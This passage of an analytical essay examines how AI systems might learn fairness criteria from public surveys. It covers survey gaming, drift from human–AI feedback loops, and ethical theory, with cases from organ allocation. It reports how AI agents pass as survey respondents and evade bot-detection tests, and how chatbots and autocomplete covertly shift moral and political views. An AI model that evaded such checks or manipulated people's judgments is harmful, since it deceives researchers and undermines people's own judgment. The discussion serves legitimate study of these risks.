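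Westwood tested the program on questionnaires but did not show that it could join a commercial survey panel and stay on it undetected. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that this is much harder, because good platforms verify devices, keep long-term records of each member's behaviour and look for coordinated answers. One of these researchers works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it, but their objection seems sound, because passing a test once does not show that the program could maintain 120 convincing identities.

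Estimates of the share of survey responses written by AI vary widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a study funded by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably written by AI, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood replied that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders examine its detector.

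*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far. The researchers tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that people rarely failed and AI agents often failed. These included instructions in transparent text that only software would read, and checks for unnatural typing. At least one of the five tests flagged 2.4% of the people tested in person, 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of those flagged online were probably people who had pasted in text or looked up answers, so the figures are not exact counts of AI agents.

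The five tests caught every agent whose designers did not know the tests. An expert who knew them in advance built an agent that evaded all four of the tests it tried to beat. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when participants earned $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would use it to make money from surveys, but someone who wants to change a rule has a different motive. Running the 120 fake respondents would cost about $750, plus the cost of getting the accounts, which is very little to anyone with a commercial interest in how a hospital allocates treatment.

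Real people can also have a chatbot write their answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. They may not all have used AI, but some of the answers obviously came from a language model. People who use a chatbot this way are not trying to change the result, but the survey would still partly record the chatbot's view of fairness.

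Most countermeasures make the sample worse in some other way. Westwood warns that harder tests may exclude people with little education or a different first language. Identity checks could put people off answering sensitive questions, and cannot guarantee that the person who logs in is the one who answers. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to vary their tests so that nobody can prepare for them. For a criterion that will affect people's lives, it seems worth paying for a random sample of addresses or for interviews in person, because fake respondents cannot easily get invited to either.

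Random invitations also limit organised campaigns by real people, which detection software cannot catch. The committee member who encouraged patients around Washington to join the lung network's exercise did nothing wrong, but a drug company or pressure group could recruit participants the same way.

### Do people actually answer strategically?

There is little direct evidence from attempts to learn fairness criteria. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment on dividing a budget. When the answers were averaged, people gave extreme ones if the best strategy was easy to work out. Results for a version of the median were mixed, although theory predicted that people would often be honest. So people exaggerate when they can see how it would help them, and a strategyproof rule may not make everyone honest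 if they don't understand it.

Most of the surveys described earlier gave people no reason to answer dishonestly. Answers about imaginary kidney patients affected nobody's treatment, and Moral Machine players' answers weren't used to program a car. Even if these people answered honestly, that is little evidence of how people would answer once a hospital had promised to use the result. Researchers would also struggle to detect exaggeration, because an exaggerated 1.0 looks the same as a sincere one. Discarding extreme answers would exclude people who really hold extreme views, including minorities with unusual needs.

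An organiser could reduce gaming by not telling people what their answers are for, but participation can make a criterion legitimate only if people know what they are deciding. Secrecy would also be unequal, because staff and well-connected groups would learn how the system works first. It would be very unlikely to last beyond the first round.

Organisers can keep their tests for fake respondents secret without this drawback. They can also withhold running totals until the survey closes, so that people cannot calculate how far to exaggerate. The survey's purpose and the rule for combining answers should be public, which is a reason to choose a rule that still works when everyone understands it, such as the median for a single number. With several weights and a divided population, using the median lets the majority decide every contested case. An organiser who wants to protect the minority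 must then either accept some gaming or decide on that protection before surveying anyone.

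## What happens when the AI changes the judgments it learns from?

Even if every respondent is real and honest, a survey can record opinions that the AI system helped to form. Suppose a hospital fits its AI system's fairness criterion to public judgments and uses it for five years. Patients and staff get used to the system's decisions, and some of them ask a chatbot whether those decisions are fair. The hospital then surveys the public again to update the criterion. This creates a feedback loop in which people's judgments train the system, the system changes their judgments, and the new judgments train the next version.

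AI can influence the fairness judgments it learns from in several ways. A chatbot can argue for a view in conversation. People can come to see an allocation as normal because they have never known another. AI-written text gets into training data. Developers can also have a language model answer surveys in place of people.

### A simple model of drift

Let x be the public's average view of how averse to inequality a system should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each version of the system has a small error b, so it acts on x + b. People then move a fraction λ of the way towards x + b. This shifts x by λb in each round, and by nλb after n rounds.

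With b = 0.02 and λ = 0.5, a public whose aversion starts at 0.50 moves by 0.01 a round and reaches 0.60 after ten rounds. In the earlier example, a system switches from (16, 1) to (6, 6) at an aversion of about 0.55. The first version acts on 0.52 and picks the unequal outcome, but by the fifth version the system acts on 0.56 and picks the equal one. An auditor who compared each version with the latest survey would find a gap of only 0.02 every time.

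The model assumes the error always points the same way. This is plausible if developers keep the same questions, respondent pool and aggregation rule, since any distortion they cause would recur. If the errors were instead random, with a typical size of 0.02, they would mostly cancel, and the typical drift after ten rounds would be about 0.03 in either direction.

The model also assumes that people follow the system. If they reacted against it just as strongly, λ would be −0.5 and x would fall to 0.40. If half followed and half reacted, the average would not move in the first round, but the two halves would start to separate, and a survey that reported only the average would not show this. Finally, the model assumes that nothing pulls people back towards their original view. How worrying the drift is therefore depends on how far people move and for how long.

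### How far do people move?

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) built a complete feedback loop in the laboratory. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A model trained on their answers classified 65% of groups as sad. New participants then judged faces, saw the model's answer after each judgment, and could change their own. They had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time before the model was introduced. Once they began seeing its answers, their initial judgments of each group were "sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% in the last block. They had moved about 40% of the way towards the model's rate on average and about 75% by the end, which makes a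 λ of 0.5 seem less implausible. When people passed judgments to other people in the same way, the bias did not grow.

The model exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate answers with a 3-point lean towards "sad", it kept the 3-point lean. When they trained it on random answers with the same lean, it said "sad" every time. People also answer inconsistently when a question of fairness is close, as in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney cases. A system trained on such answers that has to choose one patient could choose the same one every time. People who saw only its decisions would see a firm rule, even though the public was almost evenly split.

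Judgments about faces have right answers and people have little invested in them, so views about fairness may be harder to shift. The old lung allocation rules are an encouraging counterexample, because the transplant community lived under them for years and still did not want distance to count for much. But many people had not realised how heavily distance counted, and they could hardly have got used to a weighting they did not know about.

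Conversation can change moral views too. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One argued from rules, such as a rule against causing harm, and the other from overall consequences. The two groups had been alike the week before, but after the discussions they differed by 0.90 standard deviations in the weight they gave to rules and by 0.98 in the weight they gave to consequences. Two weeks later the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. Participants answered the same dilemmas each time, so some may simply have remembered the chatbot's arguments.

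In a second experiment, with 274 Americans, the rule-based chatbot made people more attached to rules, which lowered their willingness to vote for all 11 proposed policies, including compulsory organ donation and mandatory vaccination. Neither chatbot had mentioned these policies. The chatbot that argued from consequences had no consistent effect on policy views, perhaps because people who care about consequences still disagree about what a policy's consequences would be.

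In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots could make the same people stricter about some actions and more lenient about others. On a nine-point scale of immorality, their ratings of actions they had considered fairly minor rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and their ratings of more serious ones fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Both changes lasted at least two weeks. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, so they probably did not notice its influence. Their views on punishment changed much less consistently. The study had only 53 participants, most of them young.

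Larger studies of political opinion also find lasting effects, though they fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults who talked to GPT-4o changed their views 41% more than those who read a message it had written, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. If people in the drift model kept only two-fifths of each shift, x would move by 0.04 in ten rounds instead of 0.10. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments with 14,779 British adults in which AI also had sizeable effects on actions such as signing a real petition.

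An AI system can change people's attitudes without arguing openly. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026), people used a writing assistant that suggested biased ways to finish their sentences, and their attitudes moved in the direction of the bias. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that participants were unaware of the change and that telling them about the bias, before or after, did not reduce the shift. However, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before a conversation with a persuasive chatbot does help. People may find it easier to resist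 someone else's argument than a suggestion that has become part of their own sentence.

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers gave the AI a position to promote. An ordinary chatbot might have weaker effects, or effects in several directions at once. None of the experiments studied people who had lived for years under an AI system's allocations, which is the situation the drift model describes.

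### When AI models replace the respondents

Simulated respondents cost little, and developers already use models instead of people to compare answers. If each version of a criterion learned only from the previous version's answers, the public's view would no longer affect it, and the criterion would move by the full error each round. After ten rounds it would be 0.20 from where it began. But the public would still be at 0.50, so a single survey of real people would reveal the problem. When the public has moved along with the system, the same survey finds a gap of only 0.02.

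We have little reason to trust models as substitutes for the public. In the pirate experiment, their judgments of fairness often differed from people's. Shi and colleagues also found that limiting the length of a model's output made its allocations favour productivity over equality even more. A developer who limited output to save money on computing could therefore make a simulated public less egalitarian.

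AI-written text can have a similar effect more gradually, by making up a growing share of the training data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, calculated how much human data is needed to counter this. If a tenth of each new training set is fresh human data and the rest comes from the latest model, each round removes a tenth of the remaining difference between the model and the human data, so about 65% of the original difference is gone after ten rounds. Developers usually keep their old data as well, which slows the correction so much that, with the same mix of additions, the total number of rounds has to grow about a thousandfold to halve the remaining difference.

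These results assume that each model learns its data perfectly, so they do not show that a recurring error like b would disappear. They also assume that the model does not affect the fresh data. Answers from people who have spent years talking to chatbots are human data, but they may not meet this assumption.

### Where do feedback loops end?

Hardt's work belongs to the study of predictions that change what they predict, which *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalized. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use produces the same model.

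A stable model can be perfectly accurate and still have changed people's minds. Suppose 70% of people would favour the younger of two patients if the system predicted an even split, and that share rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points the prediction rises above 50%. A system that predicts 75% is exactly right, because its prediction raises the share by 5 points. By a formula from one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, however, a developer would get the smallest average squared error by predicting about 83%. Only about 77% of people would then favour the younger patient, but individual answers are easier to predict when opinion is more lopsided. Minimising error can therefore favour predictions that push opinion further in the direction it already leans.

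Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error is mathematically well behaved. Otherwise it may never settle. For example, if people always rejected whatever the system predicted, each new version would reverse the last. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later survey of the field, describes models in which inaccurate predictions also reduce people's trust in a system. An error of 0.02 is probably too small for that loss of trust to protect anyone.

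Hardt is more optimistic, and shows that retraining can settle even when the system's influence is strong. If clicks on a video depend 90% on its position on the page and 10% on its quality, suitably designed retraining will eventually rank videos by quality. This requires judgments to have a part that the system cannot affect. A video's quality plausibly does not depend on its ranking, but it is unclear whether people's views about fairness have a part that stays fixed in this way.

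Even with a fixed core, the weights can be wrong if the system influences some views more than others. Suppose people's independent views give urgency and survival equal weight, but half of the system's weight on urgency feeds back into their judgments while none of its weight on survival does. By Hardt's equations, urgency ends up with twice the weight of survival.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked which preferences an AI system should satisfy when it can also change them. In their main example, Bob scores the first recommendation of conspiracy theories at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. A system built to maximise the sum of Bob's scores therefore has a reason to convert him if it runs for three steps or more. Likewise, a hospital system built to maximise patients' approval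 could do so by allocating treatment better or by getting patients to expect less.

The system could instead judge everything by Bob's initial preferences. But if he started as a believer, it would keep him one even if he later had doubts. Retraining might not help either, because a believer would ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious. The most careful one allows only policies that every possible version of Bob would prefer to having no system, and sometimes the only such policy is to do nothing. Because their examples are invented, they show what can go wrong but not how often.

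The worst ending is the one in Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, where a whole population becomes confident of the same false belief. In their model, people tell an AI what they think, the AI combines their beliefs, and people treat its answer as independent confirmation. Everyone thus counts their own opinion twice, then four times, and so on. Lock-in is certain if

(number of users) × (AI's trust in each user) × (each user's trust in the AI) > 1

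A trust of 0.1 means giving a reported belief a tenth of its stated weight. With 100 users and a trust of 0.1 in each direction, the product of the three numbers is exactly 1, so slightly more trust would exceed the threshold. Below the threshold, the group finds the truth. The threshold is easy to exceed with many users, although trust in each individual probably falls as a group grows.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a small language model. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" that was summarising their own beliefs, and on all four topics they converged near one extreme. The researchers then analysed 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT models and found that the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages tended to fall after model updates. But over the whole period, variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among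 those using GPT-3.5. When the researchers controlled for differences between users, all six measures pointed to a decline after updates, but only two were statistically significant. A narrower range of concepts also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

### When is the influence objectionable?

Institutions have always shaped opinion. Schools teach children what is fair, and people who live under a law for twenty years often come to approve of it. They may have a good reason, such as having seen it work, or they may simply be unable to imagine an alternative. Objecting to every influence on people's judgments would mean objecting to education as well as manipulation.

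Carroll and colleagues measure an AI's influence by comparing people's preferences with what those preferences would have become without the AI. This is a sensible way to measure influence, but a poor way to decide whether the influence is good. If someone raised to believe in racial hierarchy gives up that belief after talking to a chatbot, the chatbot has influenced them for the better.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes a more relevant standard. It compares the opinion changes that follow conversations with chatbots with those in deliberative polls, where people discussed the same policy proposals with one another. A control group talks to a chatbot about travel, which helps separate the effect of discussing the proposals from that of using a chatbot at all. This standard is attractive because nobody has to know the right answer in advance. But it considers only which opinions people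 reach, not how they reach them, so a chatbot could pass by flattering people into the conclusions that a good discussion would have produced.

I think influence is most objectionable when people cannot notice it or respond to it. By that standard, Williams-Ceci and colleagues' writing assistant is worse than a public board that publishes its weights and invites comment, even if the board changes just as many minds. Scale also matters, because teachers and newspapers push people in different directions, while a single model can push hundreds of millions of people the same way, so its errors do not cancel out.

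Even when a system influences people openly, its developer cannot cite their new judgments as independent evidence that the system is right, any more than a newspaper can cite its readers' agreement. This is true even if the system used a good argument and the new judgments are better than the old ones. The argument from participation is affected less, since people who change their minds openly and for reasons they can assess still have a right to decide. Relativism is affected most, because if people's judgments make a criterion fair, a system could make any criterion fair by talking people into it.

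### What could break the loop?

The most direct remedy is to take some of the judgments from people the system has not reached. In the drift model, if these people supply a fraction f of each training set and their average view stays at 0.50, the drift stops at b/f. If they supply a fifth, x moves by about 0.065 in ten rounds and never by more than 0.10. If they supply half, the limit is 0.04.

A health service could find such people by introducing the system in a few randomly chosen regions first. Comparing those regions with the others would also show how much the system was changing opinion, which a survey of users alone can't show. This works only until the last region adopts the system. For a popular chatbot, it may already be too late to make this comparison, because people who have never used one are likely to differ from users in other ways.

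A fixed reference survey is easier to arrange. The developer keeps the first survey and repeats it with the same wording and aggregation rule. In the drift model, the tenth version is 0.02 away from the latest survey but 0.11 away from the first. That gap doesn't show why opinion changed, and people may have had good reasons. If the first survey were binding, the system would lock in old views, as it did with Bob's. A binding survey from 1950, for example, would preserve opinions about disabled people that few would defend now. The developer should therefore investigate a large gap rather than automatically reverse the change.

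Changes between successive versions of the system can also serve as a warning. Hardt shows that, if the system's influence is constant, the ratio of each change to the one before reveals how strong that influence is. The process is settling if each change is half the size of the last, but in the drift model every change is the same size, so it never settles. Sampling error could easily hide changes as small as 0.01, though, and the method fails if opinion is also shifting for other reasons.

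Expiry dates, like the one on the emergency change to the lung score, mean that somebody has to decide whether to keep a criterion. But if the only test for renewal is a new survey of people who have lived with the system, renewal repeats the feedback loop, and more frequent renewals could speed up the drift. Reviewers should therefore consider the first survey and the judgments of people the system has not reached, as well as current approval. They should also hear from people who lost out under the criterion, because the majority can easily get used to a rule that does not disadvantage them.

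## Would ethical theory do better?

Ethical theory seems a natural alternative to learning fairness criteria from the public, and many philosophers who write about AI favour some version of it. A criterion derived from an argument does not drift as people get used to an AI system, because changes in public opinion do not make the argument better or worse. But ethical theories conflict over the same trade-offs that a learned criterion is supposed to settle.

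### What an argument adds

A hospital that refuses someone treatment can explain that another patient was worse off, and that people who are worse off have a stronger claim. The patient may disagree, but they have an argument they can dispute. Weidinger and colleagues make the related point that the public can assess a principle more easily than a data set of thousands of separate choices.

Theory also gives people grounds for rejecting a popular view. Someone who believes all lives have equal worth can object to ranking patients by religion even if 90% of a town approves, while a criterion fitted to the town's judgments gives no basis for that objection. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, because people in the past accepted serious injustices and we may be making similar errors. Philosophers are also shaped by their own time, but they are at least looking for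 such errors.

Arguments are especially useful in cases that nobody has judged. Suppose respondents have compared pairs of patients who would each gain several years. A health service must then choose between a drug that gives 2,000 people one extra day each and a drug that gives one person five extra years. A power mean adds up everyone's benefits, so with p near 1 it favours the first drug, whose 2,000 extra days total almost five and a half years. But no respondent said that tiny gains to many people could outweigh a large gain to one.

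Contractualists, who ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule, can argue against adding up the days. Each of the 2,000 would lose only a day if the decision went the other way, while the one person would lose five years. Utilitarians reply that a day is worth the same whoever gets it. These arguments may not settle whether to add up the days, but they show that the researchers had answered that question by accident when they chose the formula.

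### One device, two patients

Suppose a hospital has one heart device. Clara would gain eight years from it. David would gain five, but he is worse off than she is.

A utilitarian gives the device to Clara, because eight years are more than five. Someone who gives absolute priority to the worst-off person gives it to David, and would do so even if he gained only five weeks. A prioritarian counts each of David's years for more than one of Clara's, and gives him the device if each of his years counts for more than 1.6 of hers. Contractualists would compare Clara's complaint about losing eight years with David's about losing five when he already has less, which seems to require much the same weighing.

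Other philosophers object to picking a winner outright, because the loser also had a claim. One response is to toss a coin. Another draws on John Broome's view that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. The AI & Humanity Lab's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* applies this view to AI and argues for adding randomness to automated decisions. Because the hospital cannot divide the device, it could give each patient a chance of getting it in proportion to the strength of their claim. If years gained measure that strength, Clara's chance should be 8/13, or about 62%.

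| View | Clara's chance of the device | Average years gained |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100% | 8 |
| Prioritarian, David's years count 1.4 times | 100% | 8 |
| Prioritarian, David's years count 1.7 times | 0% | 5 |
| Absolute priority to the worst-off | 0% | 5 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 6.5 |
| Lottery in proportion to years gained | 62% | 6.8 |

A survey could not change the answer of a utilitarian or of someone who gives the worst-off absolute priority. But a prioritarian has to decide how much weight to give the worse-off, and a survey could help set that weight, because no familiar argument for giving them priority shows whether it should be 1.4 or 1.7.

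Layard and Oparina's median-based estimate of inequality aversion, α = 0.48, gives a rough idea of how much more a worse-off person's gains count. In a power mean, the weight on a small gain is proportional to u^(−α), where u is how well off the person already is. If David is half as well off as Clara, each of his years counts about 2^0.48 = 1.4 times as much as hers, so his five years are worth 7 of hers and she gets the device. If he is a third as well off, each of his years counts about 1.7 times as much, so his five years are worth 8.5 of hers and he gets it.

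With the mean-based α of 0.62, the hospital would pick the same patient in both cases, and David's years would be worth 7.7 and 9.9. The aggregation rule therefore matters less here than how the hospital measures who is worse off. David might be in more pain than Clara, or poorer, or have had fewer years of life, and these measures could easily give different ratios. Someone also has to argue that answers about life satisfaction apply to a man who is worse off because he is dying young.

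A lottery would make the exact weight less important. If Clara's and David's chances were proportional to their weighted years, raising David's weight from 1.4 to 1.7 would lower Clara's chance from 53% to 48% instead of denying her the device. But the hospital would gain about a year and a half less per device, on average, than if it always chose the patient who would benefit most.

### Which theory, and whose intuitions?

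The theories disagree partly because they consider different facts. Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, imagines dividing $10 between Alice and Bob. An egalitarian gives them $5 each. If Alice contributed $3 to producing the money and Bob contributed $2, a libertarian gives Alice $6 and Bob $4. If Alice earned only $1 of her contribution through work and Bob earned all of his, someone who rewards effort gives Alice about $3.33 and Bob about $6.67. A utilitarian is indifferent between all divisions unless an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more.

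We cannot choose between the theories by collecting more data. In another of Leben's examples, an algorithm rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Of the prisoners it rates as high risk, 90% reoffend, whether they are white or Black. But among those who do not reoffend, it wrongly rates about 17% of Black prisoners as high risk, compared with 10% of white prisoners. This can count as fair to someone who thinks designers are responsible mainly for what their predictions are meant to achieve, but not to someone who thinks undeserved punishment should fall equally on both groups.

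A developer could ask philosophers to choose the fairness criteria. Susan and Michael Anderson built a system that learned rules from professional ethicists' judgments about cases. Kim and colleagues object that to confirm that ethicists are usually right, we would have to find the right answers some other way, and we could then use those answers directly.

Studies suggest that irrelevant factors affect philosophers' moral judgments too. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman compared how professional philosophers and other people judged moral dilemmas, including whether to kill one person to save five from a runaway trolley. The order of the cases affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, philosophers also gave different answers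 when the same outcomes were described as lives saved or as lives lost. Encouraging people to pause and consider other versions of the case did not reduce these effects, and philosophers who said they were experts on the issue were no less susceptible. Kim and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that ethicists' intuitions are as vulnerable to such factors as anyone else's.

This is a serious problem for a system trained on philosophers' verdicts. It affects their arguments less, because other people can check those without sharing the author's intuitions. But reflective equilibrium tests principles against judgments about cases, so unstable judgments can still influence which theory someone adopts. If they adopted a theory because it fitted judgments that depended on the order of the cases, that theory is not an independent check on intuition.

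A developer who cannot choose one ethical theory could split their confidence between theories, perhaps 60% in one and 40% in another. Gabriel points out that this does not resolve disagreement, since the developer would still have to justify those percentages to people who would choose different ones.

### Principles that make facts relevant

Kim and colleagues propose a hybrid of theory and observation. Principles set the conditions that an action must meet, and observation shows whether it meets them. One of their three principles requires that an agent's reasons for acting still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acts the same way. In their notation, an agent a may do A for reasons C only if

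◇_a P(∀x (C(x) ⇒_x A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

Here P means "it is physically possible that", ◇_a means "a can rationally believe that", and the arrow means that someone takes C as justifying A. Roughly, the agent must be able to believe that everyone could act on these reasons while the reasons still held.

Suppose an ambulance driver wants to use the siren on every trip, emergency or not, because it saves time. If every ambulance did this, motorists might start to ignore sirens, and using one would no longer save time. Researchers can ask motorists whether they would ignore sirens in that case. The answers would help show whether the driver's plan is ethical, even though the question isn't about ethics. A doctor who exaggerates a patient's urgency to move them up a waiting list would fail the same test, since urgency ratings would become useless if every doctor did it.

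The other two principles require agents to respect other people's autonomy and, among the actions that remain, to maximise total benefit. Sometimes the physics of a situation determines what these principles require, so public opinion is irrelevant. If a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows close behind, braking might cause a collision, but not braking will certainly kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. Kim and colleagues conclude that the driver must brake to respect the pedestrian's autonomy.

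In the device case, the hybrid does little better than utilitarianism. The hospital can give the device to either patient without violating anyone's autonomy or relying on reasons that would fail if everyone acted on them. The hybrid then favours Clara because giving her the device maximises total benefit. But Kim and colleagues concede that one could reasonably maximise the benefit of the worst-off person instead, or combine efficiency with equality. They use the simple total because they think it is close enough for many practical purposes, but it is not close enough for choosing between Clara and David.

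In *Declarative Ethics for AI Systems*, Hooker (2024) later proposed treating fairness between groups as maximising a social welfare function, which brings back the question of which function to use. Kim and colleagues say that in their approach learning from people "does none of the normative work", so p would have to come from argument. But they do not defend their principles in detail, and their method does not produce a value for p.

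### Agreement without a shared theory

Gabriel gives two reasons not to look for the true moral theory and program it into machines. Every leading theory has implications that seem badly wrong in some cases. Even if someone found the true theory, reasonable people would still disagree with it, so building it into powerful systems would impose one group's values on everyone else. He would rather find principles that people can accept for different reasons. A religious believer and an atheist might both oppose torture, for example, without agreeing about why it is wrong.

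He considers human rights the most promising source of such principles, but sees a trade-off. People widely accept rights against violence and interference, but these give an AI system little guidance on how to distribute scarce goods. Rights to health care or education give more guidance but have less support. Lists of principles for AI have a similar weakness. A review of 84 such lists found that they converged on ideas such as transparency, fairness and privacy, but that their authors meant different things by these words.

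Nelson (2026), in *What Do We Want From AI?*, is more hopeful about existing agreement. He recommends starting from public values, the goals that nearly everyone in a society endorses even if they disagree about how to reach them. In a survey of more than 2,000 Americans by the policy scholar Barry Bozeman, over 90% supported equal access to civil rights, gender equality and physical safety, and over 80% supported access to health care and the protection of minority interests. Nelson thinks such values change more slowly than opinions about particular technologies, and wants people to discuss how to apply them instead of just answering polls. Public values could help rule out discriminatory criteria, but wide support for access to health care is no reason to prefer Clara to David, since both need care.

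Developers often say that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that this leaves too much undecided and offers the wrong kind of justification. They think AI systems should follow principles that come from a fair process, because the people affected are owed a justification they can accept despite their different values. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, also want everyone affected to have good reason to accept what a system does, and argue that crowdsourced judgments, human feedback and written constitutions all fall short of this standard. Perhaps no way of allocating the device could meet it if everyone must accept the particular result, but it is easier to meet if David only has to accept the procedure.

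*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the people affected by an AI system negotiate standards for each role it plays. A driving system should meet the standards of good driving, and an assistant those of good assistance. The paper points out that annotators who compare chatbot answers are usually judging how helpful or harmful an answer is, so their choices are already evidence of a standard more than of what they want for themselves. Negotiation can also protect people whom a vote would ignore. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the standard could give copyright holders a veto.

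Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. That is plausible for a norm such as "nobody may buy a higher place on the list". If negotiations fail, they suggest asking what people would have agreed to, or letting people use separate systems where this doesn't affect others. But Clara and David cannot use separate systems to allocate one device, and two people who disagree about how much weight to give David's years will probably also disagree about what everyone would have agreed to.

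Someone then has to combine the competing views. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that social choice theory can help developers decide what to do when people's input conflicts, whether people compare answers or propose general principles. The alternative is to leave that decision to the training method. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject satisfying aggregate preferences as the goal of AI but accept that combining people's answers can be a useful way to pursue other goals. For example, a negotiating group that had narrowed the weight to between 1.4 and 1.7 could take the median of its members' figures without believing that being the median makes a weight fair.

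### A floor beneath public opinion

Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that negotiation is risky when many of the parties hold harmful values, because it may end up endorsing those values. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. They note that in some countries a majority of adults held this belief, and a system fitted to local opinion there would endorse it too.

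They propose replacing aggregated preferences with a fixed floor, under which an AI system should aim to be competent and must be accurate, honest and lawful while doing so. They chose these standards because each can be tested by something other than popularity. Researchers can compare a system's claims with reality, its advice with the results, and its stated confidence with its internal probabilities. Above the floor, systems may adapt to local values on questions that no external test can settle.

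The floor does not settle the choice between Clara and David, because a competent, accurate, honest and lawful system could pick either. The proposal therefore limits what a learned criterion may do but does not replace it. It also seems too weak to guarantee fair treatment. If a country's law put members of one caste at the back of every queue, a system could apply that law accurately, honestly and predictably. Kazeev and Phan say that supporting the rule of law does not mean endorsing every statute, but objecting to this one requires a principle of equality, which is not on their list. Adding it would be difficult on their own terms, because equality cannot be tested against reality as accuracy can.

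### When a commission overrules a survey

Germany has tried putting a principle of equality above public preferences. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the federal transport ministry and chaired by a former constitutional judge published twenty rules for automated driving. One prohibits a car in an unavoidable accident from distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission also rejected offsetting victims against one another, though it said that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable.

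The commission and the Moral Machine's players both put human lives before animals' and gave some weight to the number of people harmed. Their apparent conflict over gender largely disappeared once people could choose equal treatment. The real conflict is over age, because many people still rejected equal treatment of a child and an elderly person when researchers offered it.

The commission's rule reflects the idea that everyone has equal dignity, which is also a foundation of German constitutional law. But a utilitarian could favour the child because the child probably has more years ahead, and a prioritarian could do so because the child has lived fewer years. The commission therefore chose one theory over a popular view that other theories support, so it would be misleading to describe this as theory correcting the public. The commission may still have been right, especially since a car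 can easily misjudge someone's age in a split second.

The US lung score gives extra points to patients under 18, and few people seem to see this as an insult to older patients' dignity. The reason may be that a self-driving car would be choosing whom to hit, while a hospital is choosing whom to help. That fits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view that standards should depend on a system's role, and it suggests that a principle that works on the road needs further argument before hospitals adopt it.

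### Who draws the limits?

The German rule suggests using theory to set the limits and public judgments to choose within them. A hospital could forbid its system from considering religion, sex or wealth, forbid weights that favour the better-off, and then use a survey to decide how much extra David's years should count. Developers would have to enforce the prohibitions separately from the score. If considering a patient's religion only took 10 points off an allocation's score, the system would still do it whenever doing so added 11. Gabriel cautions that it may be hard to guarantee respect for rights in a system that learns by maximising a score.

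This arrangement relies on the public to set an exact trade-off, the kind of judgment it makes least reliably. Ethical theory does not specify an exact trade-off either, so the main reason to let the public choose one would be that people have a right to decide, not that they are likely to be correct.

The limits can also decide the outcome by themselves. Suppose the hospital allows David's years to count between 1 and 1.5 times as much as Clara's. His five years are then worth at most 7.5 of hers, so she gets the device whatever the public thinks. If the permitted range is 1.7 to 3, David always gets it. The survey matters only if the range includes weights on both sides of 1.6. Whoever sets the range could therefore choose who gets the device and still say the public had decided.

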